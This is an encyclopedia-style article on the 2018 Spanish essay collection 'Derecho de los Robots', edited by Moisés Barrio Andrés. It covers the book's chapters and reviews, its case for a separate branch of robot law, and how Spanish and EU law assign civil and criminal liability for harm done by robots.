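# "Derecho de los Robots" (2018), edited by Moisés Barrio Andrés

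## The book, its authors and its reception

*Derecho de los Robots* ("Robot Law") is a Spanish collection of ten essays on the legal treatment of robots and artificial intelligence (AI). Wolters Kluwer published the 267-page volume in March 2018 under its La Ley imprint. The editor, Moisés Barrio Andrés, is a legal counsel at Spain's Council of State, which advises the government on legal questions. He also wrote the chapter containing the main thesis, that robots need their own branch of law. His contributors apply this idea to liability, crime, employment, tax, legal practice, health care and ethics.

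Spain had no general statute on robots in 2018. If a robot injured someone, a court would apply the Civil Code's rules on fault or consumer law on defective products. Employment and tax questions fell under rules written for human workers and ordinary machines. Such rules mostly assume that a person makes the decisions and a machine carries them out, which is less true of a robot that learns and chooses between courses of action. In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution asking the European Commission to propose civil law rules on robotics. Much of the Spanish writing on the subject over the next two years starts from that resolution.

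Besides rules on one subject, a branch of law has its own principles and usually its own university courses, textbooks and specialists. On the back cover of the second edition (Barrio Andrés, 2019, *Derecho de los Robots*), the publisher compares the hoped-for discipline of robot law with labour law and environmental law, which lawyers came to treat as separate fields.

A. Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, wrote the prologue, which is at most four pages long. He had edited *Robot Law* (2016), an English-language collection with the same title, with Ryan Calo and Ian Kerr. Barrio Andrés takes from Calo the three properties that he thinks set robots apart in law. Froomkin's involvement also links the Spanish book to this earlier North American work, but prologues are partly a courtesy, so his doesn't prove that he accepts the case for a separate branch of law.

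### The editor

Barrio Andrés wrote about internet law before he turned to robots. His *Derecho público e Internet* (2017) is a 186-page study of how public authorities regulate the internet. Its title page lists him as counsel at the Council of State, doctor of law, and lecturer in internet law at the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid. In the same year he published *Fundamentos del Derecho de Internet*, a general treatise on the internet's infrastructure, digital services, data protection and intellectual property. In 2018 he published a short book on the internet of things (everyday objects with sensors and a network connection).

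According to DES's speaker page *Moisés Barrio*, Barrio also founded the software company IDESOFT in 1992 and ran it for many years, and he serves as the Council of State's data protection officer.

This background shapes the book's plan. Barrio Andrés had just spent several years arguing that the internet deserved its own legal field, so he was well placed to make the same case for robots, and he called his chapter "From internet law to robot law". He had also written two books on one new discipline, which gave him a professional interest in announcing another and gives readers some reason for caution.

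### The chapters and their authors

The table is based on the contents pages. Each page range runs from a chapter's first page to the page before the next chapter, so it may include a blank page.

| Chapter | Author | Subject | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Juan García-Prieto Cuesta | What a robot is: history, definition, types, an introduction to AI | 25–60 |
| II | Moisés Barrio Andrés | From internet law to robot law | 61–86 |
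| III | Ana María Aransay Alejandre | Earlier initiatives and proposals for regulating robots | 87–106 |
| IV | Juan Gómez-Riesco Tabernero de Paz | Civil liability for harm where no contract links the parties | 107–130 |
| V | Elena María Domínguez Peco | Criminal law | 131–150 |
| VI | Esther Puente Pérez | Employment law | 151–166 |
| VII | Mario Segura Alastrué | Public finance and tax, including a robot tax and universal basic income | 167–188 |
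| VIII | Darío López Rincón | The legal profession | 189–202 |
| IX | Roberto García Portero | Health care, including surgical robots | 203–228 |
| X | Ángel Manuel Sánchez García | Ethics, from myth and film to AI | 229–256 |

The book opens with a short presentation and Froomkin's prologue, and ends with a bibliography. The technical chapter is the longest, at 36 pages, and the chapter on the legal profession is the shortest, at 14.

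Wolters Kluwer has not made the full text openly available. What is publicly known about the chapters comes from the table of contents, two reviews and the contributors' later writing. The reviews are González Estévez (2018), in *Robotics and the law*, and Caballero Trenado (2019), in *Reseña*. Caballero Trenado goes through all ten chapters and quotes from several, with page numbers. González Estévez summarises the editor's chapter closely and the first, third, fourth and last chapters more briefly, but covers those on crime, employment, tax, legal practice and health care in a single sentence.

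Most of the contributors seem to be practitioners. González Estévez lists their fields as the legal profession, public prosecution, physiotherapy, medicine, electronic engineering, the notariat, labour inspection and tax inspection. He does not match these fields to names or chapters, though the prosecutor may well have written the chapter on crime and the tax inspector the chapter on tax.

The book benefits from contributors who apply rules for a living. They tend to ask what happens when a robot arrives in a workplace or an operating theatre, and the headings reflect this. The employment chapter has sections on social security contributions for robots, the prevention of occupational risks and workers' participation in the company. In the health chapter, García Portero covers safety and marketing first, then liability, then privacy. An inspector or a hospital's lawyer would routinely deal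 with these matters, and a purely academic book might have omitted some of them.

The collection covers many areas of law, so it treats each one briefly. Its ten chapters share 232 pages, or about 23 each including title pages. Gómez-Riesco covers civil liability in 24 pages, whereas Díaz Alabart (2018), a professor of civil law, gives it nearly 120 pages of text in *Robots y responsabilidad civil*, with separate headings for who may claim, what counts as a defect, which defences a producer has and when a claim expires. A lawyer with an actual case would probably want her book, while someone who wanted to see how widely robots raise problems across the legal system would do better with Barrio Andrés's collection.

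### Was it the first of its kind?

Caballero Trenado calls the volume the first of its kind in Spanish. The publisher, slightly more cautiously, calls it a pioneer in the language on the back of the second edition. Whether either claim is right depends on which books count as the same kind.

An earlier Spanish book on robots and law, De Asís Roig's (2014) 101-page *Una mirada a la robótica desde los derechos humanos*, appeared about four years before *Derecho de los Robots*. The library record dates it to 2014, but McMillan (2018), in a review of the book, gives 2015. As McMillan describes it, De Asís's subject is ethics and human rights. He treats robotics as one of five emerging technologies, alongside the internet, biomedicine, neuroscience and nanotechnology, and asks what happens to rights when a robot interferes with other people, causes harm, or starts to resemble a moral agent. He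 raises the possibility of legal personality for machines and holds that ethics needs law to put its conclusions into effect. But McMillan mentions no survey of the branches of positive law, such as criminal, labour and tax law.

The harder case for the claim is a 2016 book by Alejandro Sánchez del Campo Redonet, *Reflexiones de un replicante legal* ("Reflections of a legal replicant"), from the rival publisher Thomson Reuters Aranzadi. *Recensión. Reflexiones de un replicante legal* (López Jiménez, 2019) summarises its fifteen chapters, which overlap heavily with *Derecho de los Robots*. The first five cover the personality of robots, liability for the damage they do, criminal law, employment and privacy. Later chapters discuss care robots, autonomous weapons, recommendations for legislators and how technology will change lawyers' work. Sánchez del Campo also makes concrete proposals, such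 as special zones where developers could test robots in real conditions without breaking the law or asking for permits. He follows the Italian scholar Erica Palmerini in this and takes Japan and South Korea as models.

The Spanish lawyer Sánchez del Campo had surveyed robots across several branches of law two years before Barrio Andrés's volume came out. His book differs in being a single-author work of 153 pages for a wide readership, and it also covers 3D printing, bitcoin, immortality and, in the last chapter, the intellectual property problems of time travel in *Back to the Future Part II*. López Jiménez mentions no chapter on tax and no proposal for a new discipline. The earlier book is still relevant to any claim that Barrio Andrés's volume was the "first", but Caballero Trenado does not mention it.

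The most similar collective work is Navas Navarro, Górriz López and colleagues (2017), *Inteligencia artificial. Tecnología. Derecho*, which Tirant lo Blanch published in Valencia. Its six authors arranged most of it by technology: civil drones, self-driving vehicles, blockchain and smart contracts, 3D printers, cyborgs. The chapters mostly address private-law questions, above all who is liable when the product fails. One chapter, on robotics and AI in legal services, has the same subject as López Rincón's. None is devoted to crime, employment or tax. Readers who start from a device will find this book handier than *Derecho de los Robots*, which better suits those who start from a field of law.

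Journal articles had also begun to appear. In *Regulación legal de la robótica y la inteligencia artificial*, published in a University of León law journal, Santos González (2017) set out to identify the legal challenges of robotics and artificial intelligence.

Two more books came out in 2018, both from the Madrid publisher Reus. The first is Díaz Alabart's study of liability. Its Madrid legal deposit number is 15690, well above the 4335 of *Derecho de los Robots*, which suggests it came out later in the year. The second is *Los robots y el Derecho*, a 121-page collection of four essays coordinated by Carlos Rogel Vide. López Jiménez (2021), in *Recensión a Rogel Vide, Carlos (Coord.): Los Robots y el Derecho*, describes it as written from the perspective of private law. Three of its authors taught civil law and one administrative law, and they wrote on robots and persons, the capacities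 of machines and humans, control and cybercrime, and civil liability. The collection is narrower than *Derecho de los Robots* and its team is more academic. Rogel Vide and Díaz Alabart both firmly oppose legal personality for robots.

The claim is defensible only in a modest form. Barrio Andrés's volume appears to be the first in Spanish to cover many branches of law under the name "Derecho de los Robots", with a separate chapter and author for each, and to argue that the results belong to one new field. Tax and social security are the clearest additions to what earlier authors had covered.

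### Reviews

González Estévez reviewed the book in issue 9 of *Consorseguros* (autumn 2018), under the Spanish title *La robótica y el derecho* and with a parallel English version. The magazine belongs to the Consorcio de Compensación de Seguros, a state body that pays certain claims not covered by private insurers, where he ran the customer care service. He calls the authors prestigious and praises the range of their professions. His insurance perspective shows in his account of the liability chapter, where he picks out compulsory insurance and compensation funds. He raises no objections to the book and ends with his own call for government and the private sector to cooperate so that Spanish legislators can act quickly.

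Caballero Trenado, who taught law and new technologies at the Universidad Internacional de La Rioja, published her review in the *Revista de Derecho Privado* of the Universidad Externado de Colombia. She praises the book even more warmly and also criticises nothing. She calls Aransay's position "brilliant and bold", Domínguez's conclusion on criminal law brave and new, López Rincón's reflections original and rich, and the whole book essential reading. The index CLASE classes her review as descriptive and meant for a general readership, which seems fair because she reports each author's conclusions and rarely asks whether the argument holds.

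She had also reviewed another of Barrio Andrés's books in the Catalan journal *IDP* in February 2019. In *Reseña del libro Internet de las cosas, de Moisés Barrio Andrés* (2019), Caballero Trenado credits him with a sculptor's chisel and an entomologist's skill. Reviewing an author twice is not improper, but two such reviews in one year come from an admirer and carry less weight than one from a sceptic would.

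Book reviews in Spanish law journals are often kind, so the lack of criticism could be habit. But even a mild reviewer like López Jiménez, in his notice of the Rogel Vide collection, says that the contributors might have gone deeper on industry self-regulation and on civil liability. The point about civil liability would apply at least as strongly to a 24-page chapter, yet neither reviewer of *Derecho de los Robots* makes it. Nor does either test the book's central proposal against the obvious alternative of amending the existing branches of law one by one. The two reviews are therefore a good guide to what the book contains, but they offer little evidence of how sound its arguments are.

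Both reviewers also misprint the file number of the Parliament's resolution as 2015/2013. The correct number is 2015/2103(INL).

### The second edition and later citations

A second edition followed in November 2019, twenty months after the first, with the same ten authors and Froomkin's prologue. The publisher announced updates and one new chapter, which sets out general principles for the field. The library record for Barrio Andrés and Aransay Alejandre (2019), *Derecho de los robots*, lists 308 pages, 41 more than the first edition. A new edition so soon suggests that the first had sold reasonably well, or at least that the publisher expected continued demand for books on the subject.

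The book reached libraries outside Spain. The digital library of Brazil's Superior Court of Justice holds scans of the first edition's opening pages, and a joint catalogue of Central American universities lists the second edition under Barrio-Andrés, Aransay Alejandre and colleagues (2019).

Some of the later citations are the editor's own, and these advertise the book but are not evidence of its influence. Six months after the book came out, *Robótica, inteligencia artificial y Derecho* (Barrio Andrés, 2018), a paper for the Elcano Royal Institute, a Madrid think tank, referred readers to García-Prieto's chapter for the history of the word "robot". (The paper's footnote dates the Czech play that introduced the word to 1929, but Karel Čapek published *R.U.R.* in 1920.)

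*Responsabilidad en inteligencia artificial*, an article on liability in a University of Salamanca journal, includes the book in its bibliography. The entry lists all ten authors but misspells the editor's surname as "Barrios Andrés". The very long bibliography also includes the Tirant volume, Díaz Alabart's monograph and *Los robots y el Derecho*. This suggests that the article's writer considered Barrio Andrés's collection part of the standard Spanish literature on the subject, though the entry alone does not show which chapter, if any, influenced the argument.

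The book's central idea was in circulation by March 2019, when Lacruz Mantecón wrote in *Cibernética y Derecho Europeo* that lawyers were debating the emergence of a law of robotics as a discipline. He was one of the four authors in the Rogel Vide collection, and his article appeared in *Diario La Ley*, a legal daily from Barrio Andrés's publisher.

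## What counts as a robot, and whether robots need their own branch of law

A branch of law for robots needs a way to tell robots from other machines. Juan García-Prieto Cuesta offers one in chapter I, and Barrio Andrés offers a slightly different one in chapter II before he argues for the new branch.

García-Prieto starts with early mechanisms and automata and moves through factory automation to modern robots and AI. According to the first edition's contents pages, he spends about two pages on the definition and then classifies robots by complexity, components and use. Under components he lists electromechanical robots, microscopic ones such as nanorobots and molecular machines, and "softbots", which are programs without a body. The uses include surgery, prosthetics, warfare, education, toys and art. González Estévez notes that the chapter also covers Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws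 of robotics and the later "zeroth" law, which forbids robots to harm humanity.

In Caballero Trenado's summary, people use the word "robot" in many senses but agree that a robot's architecture is essentially software. In the next chapter, however, a robot must also have a body.

### The sense-think-act test

Barrio Andrés defines a robot in the strict sense as a "mechanical object that takes in its surroundings, processes what it perceives" and then acts on the world (González Estévez's English version). Under this sense-think-act test, a robot has sensors that detect changes around it, a processor that selects a response, and actuators, such as motors or mechanical arms, that carry it out. The wording is close to a 2015 definition by Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington.

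The definition dates from 2018, but the most useful examples come from two later articles. *De Nuevo Sobre la Persona Robótica* (Barrio Andrés, 2024) compares a laptop, a remote-controlled car and a driverless car. A laptop with a camera can perceive and process its surroundings to some extent, but does not act on the physical world. A remote-controlled car with a camera detects and affects what is around it, but a human drives it. A driverless car perceives, processes and acts on its own. Calo had already used the first two examples to make the same point.

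Later that year, Barrio Andrés (2024) gave a much wider definition in *Cuestiones actuales del Derecho de los robots*, published in the journal *Teoría y Derecho*. He defines a robot as any device that can affect the outside world in response to a trigger it detects. This includes programmable thermostats, software that buys and sells shares as the market moves, missile defence systems and androids.

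| Device | Source of the example | Strict definition (2018) | Wide definition (late 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop with a camera | Barrio Andrés, early 2024 | No, because it does not act physically | Probably not |
| Remote-controlled car | Barrio Andrés, early 2024 | No, because a human makes the decisions | Yes, on a literal reading: it moves when it detects a signal |
| Driverless car | Barrio Andrés, early 2024 | Yes | Yes |
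| Programmable thermostat | Barrio Andrés, late 2024 | Doubtful, because it hardly "thinks" | Yes |
| Trading algorithm | Barrio Andrés, late 2024 | No, because it has no body | Yes |
| Chatbot | Siri and Alexa in Barrio Andrés, 2018; ChatGPT in Barrio Andrés, early 2024 | No, because it only supplies information | Unclear; more likely if it can also place orders or control devices |

Barrio Andrés gives the strict answers for the first three devices and the wide answers for the thermostat and the trading algorithm. The other answers follow from the wording of the definitions. The thermostat is a hard case for the strict definition because it senses the temperature, compares it with a setting and switches on the heating. In the early 2024 article, he adds that an intelligent robot processes its data with AI techniques, which would exclude an ordinary thermostat. The wide definition omits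 that condition, so it covers many household appliances.

The requirement of a body causes more trouble. Barrio Andrés writes that a machine does not act merely by providing digital information, and he accepts that this excludes computer programs. Yet he opens the same article by using "robot" for both robots and AI systems. He had also done this in his 2018 paper for the Elcano Institute. There he discusses Siri and Alexa, which he says need not have a tangible form, and a page later lists the capacity to cause physical harm among the features that unite "all these artefacts".

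He merges the two because he expects robots and AI systems to fuse into one category, just as telephone calls, which once had their own copper network, now travel over the internet like email. This prediction is a weak basis for a legal definition. In early 2024 he conceded that nobody yet knows whether the two technologies will converge or diverge. The telephone comparison also fits poorly, since a program that drafts contracts doesn't acquire a body as it improves, even if another program of the same type drives a car.

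### The three properties

The three properties Barrio Andrés borrows are corporeality, unpredictability and social impact, which Calo called embodiment, emergence and social valence. The early 2024 article cites Calo's *Robots as Legal Metaphors* (2016) for them, but Calo had already set them out in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), which compares robotics with the internet. There he called a technology exceptional if lawmakers have to change rules or institutions systematically to keep, or deliberately alter, an existing balance of values. A technology could meet this standard without needing a separate branch of law, so Barrio Andrés goes further than Calo.

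Because a robot is corporeal, it can injure people and damage things. Barrio Andrés contrasts this with internet law, which deals mostly with data and treats harm mainly as economic loss. Legislators also gave online platforms generous protection from liability for what their users do. Under section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996, for example, a social network is not liable when one user defrauds another through the service. Barrio Andrés thinks such immunities should not protect the maker of a robotic platform that physically hurts someone.

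Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, replied to Calo in *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015). According to Barrio Andrés, Balkin objected that focusing on robots' physical bodies leads lawyers to neglect software that does similar damage. A learning algorithm can change the temperature of a house, unlock its doors or call the police. Other algorithms trade shares, defame, defraud or seduce. The effects are physical, economic, social or emotional, and often several of these at once.

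Barrio Andrés agrees with Balkin and strengthens the objection by asking whether an avatar in a virtual world is a robot. In response, he proposes that robots and AI systems both carry black boxes, like those in aircraft, to record their activity and the orders they receive. An investigator could then work out what happened and who or what was responsible. The proposal seems sensible, but it helps with proof after an accident and doesn't explain why a legal field should be limited to machines with bodies. Because he wants the recorders in AI systems as well, the proposal rather suggests that the field shouldn't be limited that way.

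Unpredictability is the property with the widest support, and Barrio Andrés says that scholars accept it unanimously. He means that these systems adapt to circumstances and sometimes find solutions no human would have reached. His example is AlphaGo, the Google program that beat leading Go players with moves they had not considered. This is difficult for lawyers because criminal intent and reasonable care are ideas about human minds, while a designer may have built the machine to surprise its users. Many robots also receive new data and software continuously over the internet, so a car might change its behaviour overnight through an update its owner knows nothing about. But a system does not need a body to be unpredictable in these ways, and AlphaGo does not have one.

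Robots' social impact begins with how people react to them. In experiments by the psychologist Peter Kahn, participants did not think humanlike robots were alive, but they attributed mental states to them and did not treat them as mere objects. Kahn suggested that robots might belong to a new category of being. Balkin thinks the problem lies elsewhere. He argues that people rarely mistake a robot for a living thing but will let one stand in for an animal or a person for a particular purpose, which he calls the substitution effect. A robot pet, for example, is a "special-purpose animal".

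Barrio Andrés describes this view as "somewhat divergent" from Kahn's and does not really contest it. He adds that the tendency is not exclusive to robots, and cites the film *Her*, in which a man falls in love with an operating system. He suggests that speech has always seemed more human than movement.

He also builds Balkin's idea into the new branch. As González Estévez summarises chapter II, robot law would have two purposes: distributing the rights and responsibilities that arise from the actions of non-human beings, and dealing with the social impact of replacing humans with robots and AI systems. These correspond closely to the two problems that Lacruz Mantecón finds in Balkin's article, but the second is broader here. Balkin describes how people treat a machine that takes someone's place, whereas "replacing humans" can easily include unemployment, which the book discusses in its chapters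 on work and tax.

Chapter II takes the three properties that distinguish robots from Calo, but its legal programme comes from Balkin, who criticises Calo's approach. Balkin doubts that a technology has essential qualities, because what matters about it depends on how people use it. He compares the internet of 1991 with that of 2015. In 2024, Barrio Andrés repeats this point about use but still calls the three properties essential. With Balkin's corrections, unpredictability is the strongest of the three, and it would support a law of autonomous systems better than a law of robots.

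### The case for a separate branch

Barrio Andrés argues that the applications he studies all belong to a single area of research, robotics, and that their shared technical features justify a separate field of law. This is hard to reconcile with chapter I, where García-Prieto includes molecular machines, surgical robots, toys and softbots in one classification. If AI systems also count as robots, the group has little in common beyond a degree of autonomy.

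The claim that robots create new legal problems is stronger. In a passage that Caballero Trenado quotes, Barrio Andrés lists privacy, civil and criminal liability, consumer protection and security. According to the 2024 articles, if a learning robot hurts someone, the possible defendants include its owner, user, distributor, hardware manufacturer, operating-system designer and programmer. Each may control one part of the system without understanding the whole, so a rule that makes one careless person liable may apply to nobody. This is good evidence that some law needs changing, but it leaves open whether the changes belong together in one discipline.

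The economic argument adds little to the case for a separate branch of law, because the size of the market shows only that the subject matters commercially. Barrio Andrés argues that robotics is an expanding, strategic market with large social effects, so the state has to regulate its growth. His 2018 Elcano paper says the market will reach "45 billones" of dollars by 2020. In Spanish that means 45 trillion, more than twice the size of the US economy, so he evidently meant 45 billion. The early 2024 article repeats the figure and moves the date to 2023.

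He also cites labour law and environmental law as precedents, but the comparison is less helpful than it looks, because each of those fields has a recurring conflict at its centre, while robots appear in all sorts of conflicts. Labour law grew up around the unequal bargaining power of employers and workers, and environmental law around damage to shared air, water and land. In each field, the recurring conflict lets lawyers carry principles from one case to the next.

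Lacruz Mantecón makes a related objection and thinks that robots do not, in principle, need a new branch of law. He cites Joseph Sommer, who argued in *Against Cyberlaw* (2000) that new technologies define few legal specialities. Lacruz applies this to internet law, the precedent chapter II relies on most. Criminal, civil, commercial, administrative and tax lawyers have each handled internet problems with their own methods, he says, and only the medium links the cases. Robot law may turn out like traffic law, a useful specialism that creates nothing fundamentally new. He also recalls that an early twentieth-century textbook proposed a "law of telephony", which never became much of a field.

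The best-known version of this argument dates from 1996, when the US judge Frank Easterbrook told a conference on the law of cyberspace that the subject risked becoming a "law of the horse". Courts decide many cases about horses, including disputes over sales, kicks, racing licences and veterinary care. Easterbrook said a course that collected these cases would be shallow, because students would understand each one better by learning the general law of contracts or torts. The structure of *Derecho de los Robots* gives him some support, since most of its legal chapters discuss how robots fit into an established branch of law.

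Lawrence Lessig, then at Harvard, answered Easterbrook's objection in 1999 by arguing that cyberspace was worth studying as a whole because it taught lawyers that software can control behaviour much as law does. A defender of robot law could similarly argue that robots teach lawyers something general. Much of the law assumes that somebody decided on an act, or at least could have foreseen it, and autonomous machines make that assumption less reliable in liability, criminal and copyright law alike. Lacruz Mantecón himself concedes that robots differ from the internet, through which people act, because a robot may itself be the one that acts. This is probably the best argument for the new field, though it again concerns autonomy and applies equally to software.

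The American scholars Neil Richards and William Smart doubt that robots are special even in that way. In a passage that Barrio Andrés quotes, they say that robots are sophisticated tools, no different in essence from a hammer, a word processor or a car's brakes, and will remain so for many years. He accepts this as the starting point for legal analysis, because current law generally treats robots as movable property. If they are right, most robot cases are ordinary cases about products and the people who use them. A court would then look for a responsible human, but it might not find one when the robot has learned its behaviour after sale.

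Barrio Andrés's position is milder than his call for an "autonomous" branch suggests. In the Elcano paper he says that robot law should adapt existing general law and create new law only as far as necessary. His examples of new law are the US rules on domestic drones and driverless cars. He repeats this position in both 2024 articles. In the later one he also says that simple robots raise no unusual legal problems, because product safety law covers thermostats, and workplace safety and liability rules cover assembly-line robots.

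This is all hard to disagree with, and Lacruz could accept most of it. If robot law is mainly adapted civil, criminal and labour law, the dispute is largely about how universities and publishers should organise the material. A separate label may still help specialists notice when the same problem arises in two branches of law.

### The general principles in the second edition

Robot law would have a better answer to Easterbrook if it had its own principles, and Barrio Andrés tries to supply them in the second edition (2019). He defines general principles as the guiding ideas that inspire and structure the rules on robots. They should help lawyers interpret those rules and fill gaps, which matters because the field has no legal code. He cites José Luis Piñar Mañas, a Spanish law professor, who argues that lawyers need principles more when a subject is newer and more specific, because detailed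 rules on technology can be obsolete before anyone fully applies them.

The first principle is *indemnidad*, or protection from harm. The law must protect people from any damage that a robot causes, and this duty applies from design through use. Barrio Andrés finds the idea in Asimov's laws and in a robot ethics charter that South Korea drafted in 2007. But a novelist's rules cannot bind a manufacturer, and a purely ethical rule binds only the conscience, with no legal penalty for breaking it.

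Barrio Andrés takes human dignity as his legal basis, which article 1 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights declares inviolable. He also cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, judgments of the European courts and the Council of Europe's 1997 convention on biomedicine, which puts the interests of the human being above the sole interest of society or science. He extends this priority to robotics, where he fears that companies will put the market ahead of the individual.

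Dignity gives the principle a high legal rank, but regulators cannot use it to determine how much risk to allow. Surgical robots have to cut patients, and even a very safe driverless car will sometimes hit someone. The principle is also not specific to robots, because dignity protects people equally from unsafe medicines and lifts. Judges might find it a good enough guide, but that would not show that robot law is a separate field.

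The second edition's one new chapter is almost certainly about the principles, although the back cover does not name it. The first edition's contents pages list nothing on the subject, the new pages have the running heading "Los principios generales del Derecho de los Robots", and Barrio Andrés later wrote that he had proposed these principles in the second edition.

### Robots in EU law since 2024

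The European Union has since adopted a general law that applies to "AI systems" rather than to robots as such. The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689 of 13 June 2024, defines these as machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. These outputs can influence physical or virtual environments, so a system does not need a body to be covered.

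The Act then sorts systems by risk. Barrio Andrés explains that it prohibits some uses and classes the rest as high, limited or minimal risk, because a driverless car might endanger people in ways that a spelling checker does not. He presents the Act as taking up policy ideas from the Parliament's 2017 resolution and from scholars including himself. That may be fair for its preventive aims, but the Act, unlike the resolution, is not about robots.

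In late 2024 Barrio Andrés wrote that article 6 classifies the most intelligent robots as high-risk systems. This is a loose reading, because article 6 as adopted does not classify systems by intelligence. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as machinery, toys or medical devices, or is itself such a product, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. A system can also be high-risk because of its use, for instance in recruitment or credit scoring. Software that ranks job applicants can therefore face stricter duties than an intelligent robot vacuum cleaner.

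The earlier examples are classified differently under this scheme. A chatbot fails the strict sense-think-act test but falls under the Act, and its provider must ensure users know they are dealing with a machine. An ordinary thermostat that follows human-written rules is not covered. A trading algorithm is an AI system if it learns from data, though trading is not on the list of high-risk uses. Most of the specific rules for the driverless car, the clearest robot of the six, are in EU vehicle law, including a 2022 regulation on approving fully automated driving systems.

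## Who answers for harm done by a robot, and whether a robot can be a legal person

A Spanish court cannot order a robot to pay compensation for harm, because a robot is legally property. A person or company has to answer for the harm instead, unless legislators make the robot a legal person. Three chapters of *Derecho de los Robots* deal with this problem: Aransay's on proposals for regulation, Gómez-Riesco's on civil liability and Domínguez's on criminal law.

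### What the European Parliament asked for

Aransay discusses EU institutions' initiatives and adds some notes on other legal systems. The most important text is the European Parliament's 2017 resolution. According to the Parliament's official summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, members asked the European Commission to propose a directive. Barrio Andrés lists their main requests, which included a European agency for robotics and AI, a voluntary code of ethical conduct, emergency off switches and a European register of intelligent robots.

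On liability, the Parliament asked the Commission to choose between two approaches. Under strict liability, victims have to prove only the harm and that the robot caused it. Under "risk management", the person who pays is whoever was best placed to reduce the danger, even if that person was not careless. The Supreme Court judge Marchena Gómez, in *Inteligencia artificial y responsabilidad civil*, reproduces the other options that the Parliament wanted the Commission to study:

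- compulsory insurance for some categories of robot, as for cars, which makers or owners would buy
- a fund to compensate victims when there is no insurance
- limited liability for a maker, programmer, owner or user who pays into a fund or takes out joint insurance
- either one fund for all autonomous robots or one for each category, with a single charge or regular payments
- a registration number linking each robot to its fund, so that anyone dealing with the robot could look up the limits of liability
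- in the long term, a legal status for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots, as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause"

Barrio Andrés slightly overstates the Parliament's position when he writes that it proposed recognizing the electronic person. Members only asked the Commission to explore the idea along with the other options. The resolution of February 2017 was not binding, so it gave victims no new claims and robots no legal status. The Parliament cannot propose EU legislation itself, and the Commission may refuse a request to do so if it gives reasons, as EUbusiness explained while the resolution was still a draft.

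According to González Estévez, Aransay also analyses an opinion on AI from the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and other groups. The committee adopted it on 31 May 2017 and firmly opposed legal personality for robots. It argued that liability gives makers and users a reason to prevent accidents, and that they would take less care if the robot answered for the damage. It also rejected the comparison with companies, because a human being is always ultimately responsible for a company.

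Caballero Trenado reports that Aransay comments briefly on electronic personality as a question of what the law should become, but doesn't say whether Aransay supports it.

### How an injured pedestrian could get compensation

Gómez-Riesco asks whether a robot is an object or a subject of law, meaning something that can hold rights and duties. In Caballero Trenado's summary, he thinks it would not be easy to give robots their own legal personality at present, though legislators may do so one day. Until then, compensation has to come through one of the existing liability systems.

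González Estévez discusses the solutions in more detail. Gómez-Riesco prefers strict liability in some cases and risk management in others, with compulsory insurance that limits what the parties owe. Compensation funds would cover claims that the insurance does not. He accepts much of the Parliament's list but leaves the question of electronic personhood for later.

An invented case shows how the possible routes differ. A company runs delivery robots on city pavements. One robot learns from earlier trips that it saves time by cutting close behind people waiting to cross. Nobody programmed it to do this. It later knocks down a pedestrian, who breaks a wrist.

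**Fault.** Under article 1902 of the Spanish Civil Code, the pedestrian has to show that someone was careless, for example that the company ignored reports of near misses or that the manufacturer let the robot learn without setting a minimum distance from people. If everyone took reasonable care and nobody could have foreseen the behaviour, the claim fails. The pedestrian may also not know which of the many possible defendants to sue, and Marchena adds the person who trained the machine to the list.

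Article 1903 makes employers liable for harm caused by their employees, and parents for harm caused by their children. If an employee was supervising the robot remotely and failed to stop it, the pedestrian can claim against the company under this rule. The robot is not an employee, so a judge could apply the rule to its behaviour only by analogy.

Marchena reports a suggestion of this kind by Hernáez Esteban, who writes about driverless cars. She would treat a car's owner like the parents of a child, or its user like the keeper of an animal under article 1905, and she values both rules because they leave the defendant few excuses. This is true of the animal rule, under which keepers escape liability only through force majeure or the victim's own fault. Article 1903, however, lets parents and employers argue that they took proper care, although Spanish courts seldom accept this defence. The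 animal rule suits the delivery robot rather well, since a dog also moves about, picks up habits and surprises its keeper. Another Spanish scholar, Núñez Zorrilla, thinks legislators would have to rework the rule thoroughly first.

In 2018 the rules on defective products came from a 1985 EU directive. The pedestrian would have to prove the injury, a defect in the robot and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer could still avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the robot went into circulation, or that nobody could have discovered it with the scientific knowledge of the time. The first defence is attractive when the robot learned the harmful behaviour after leaving the factory. The pedestrian's best answer is that the software was already defective because it allowed the robot to learn something dangerous.

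**Strict liability and insurance.** A special rule making operators strictly liable would be simplest for the pedestrian, who would only have to prove that the robot caused the broken wrist. Legislators would have to pass the rule and decide which robots are dangerous enough to need it. Compulsory insurance would then ensure that there was money to pay, but it cannot replace the rule, because liability insurance normally pays only what the insured person owes. If the company had no policy, a fund would pay instead. Spain already has this arrangement for cars, and the Consorcio de Compensación de Seguros, where González Estévez works, compensates the victims of uninsured drivers.

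Limiting the parties' liability, however, can leave a badly injured pedestrian without full compensation. If the insurer pays up to a fixed sum and the company owes nothing more, the pedestrian bears any loss above that sum unless the fund covers it.

Writing in late 2024, Barrio Andrés still found few court decisions and no consensus on who should pay when a robot injures someone through unexpected learned behaviour. For driverless cars, he considers an economic test that places liability on whoever could have avoided the accident at the lowest cost. He thinks the manufacturer is the most plausible candidate, since it built the hardware, designed or chose the software and can decide how much testing to do. The operator of a robot taxi might also be liable because it chose the vehicle. The delivery company in the example has a similar role, and if it receives the near-miss reports, it may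 well be able to prevent the next accident at the lowest cost.

### Criminal responsibility

Besides a harmful result, criminal law normally requires a prosecutor to prove intent or negligence, and also culpability, meaning that the offender deserves blame for the act. Barrio Andrés cites Domínguez for the easiest case, in which someone who programs a robot to steal is guilty of the theft, as they would be if they had used any other tool.

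He contrasts this with a real program that placed random orders on the darknet and bought ecstasy pills for its owner. Intent is much harder to find there, because the owner had not planned to buy drugs. A court could perhaps say that the owner should have foreseen the purchase, but that argument becomes less convincing the less likely the crime was.

According to Caballero Trenado, Domínguez asks whether autonomous robots fit existing criminal law or whether lawyers need to redefine some of its concepts. She argues that once robots are highly autonomous, the main problem is evidence. Investigators have to trace authorship from programmers and designers to owners and find out what each did.

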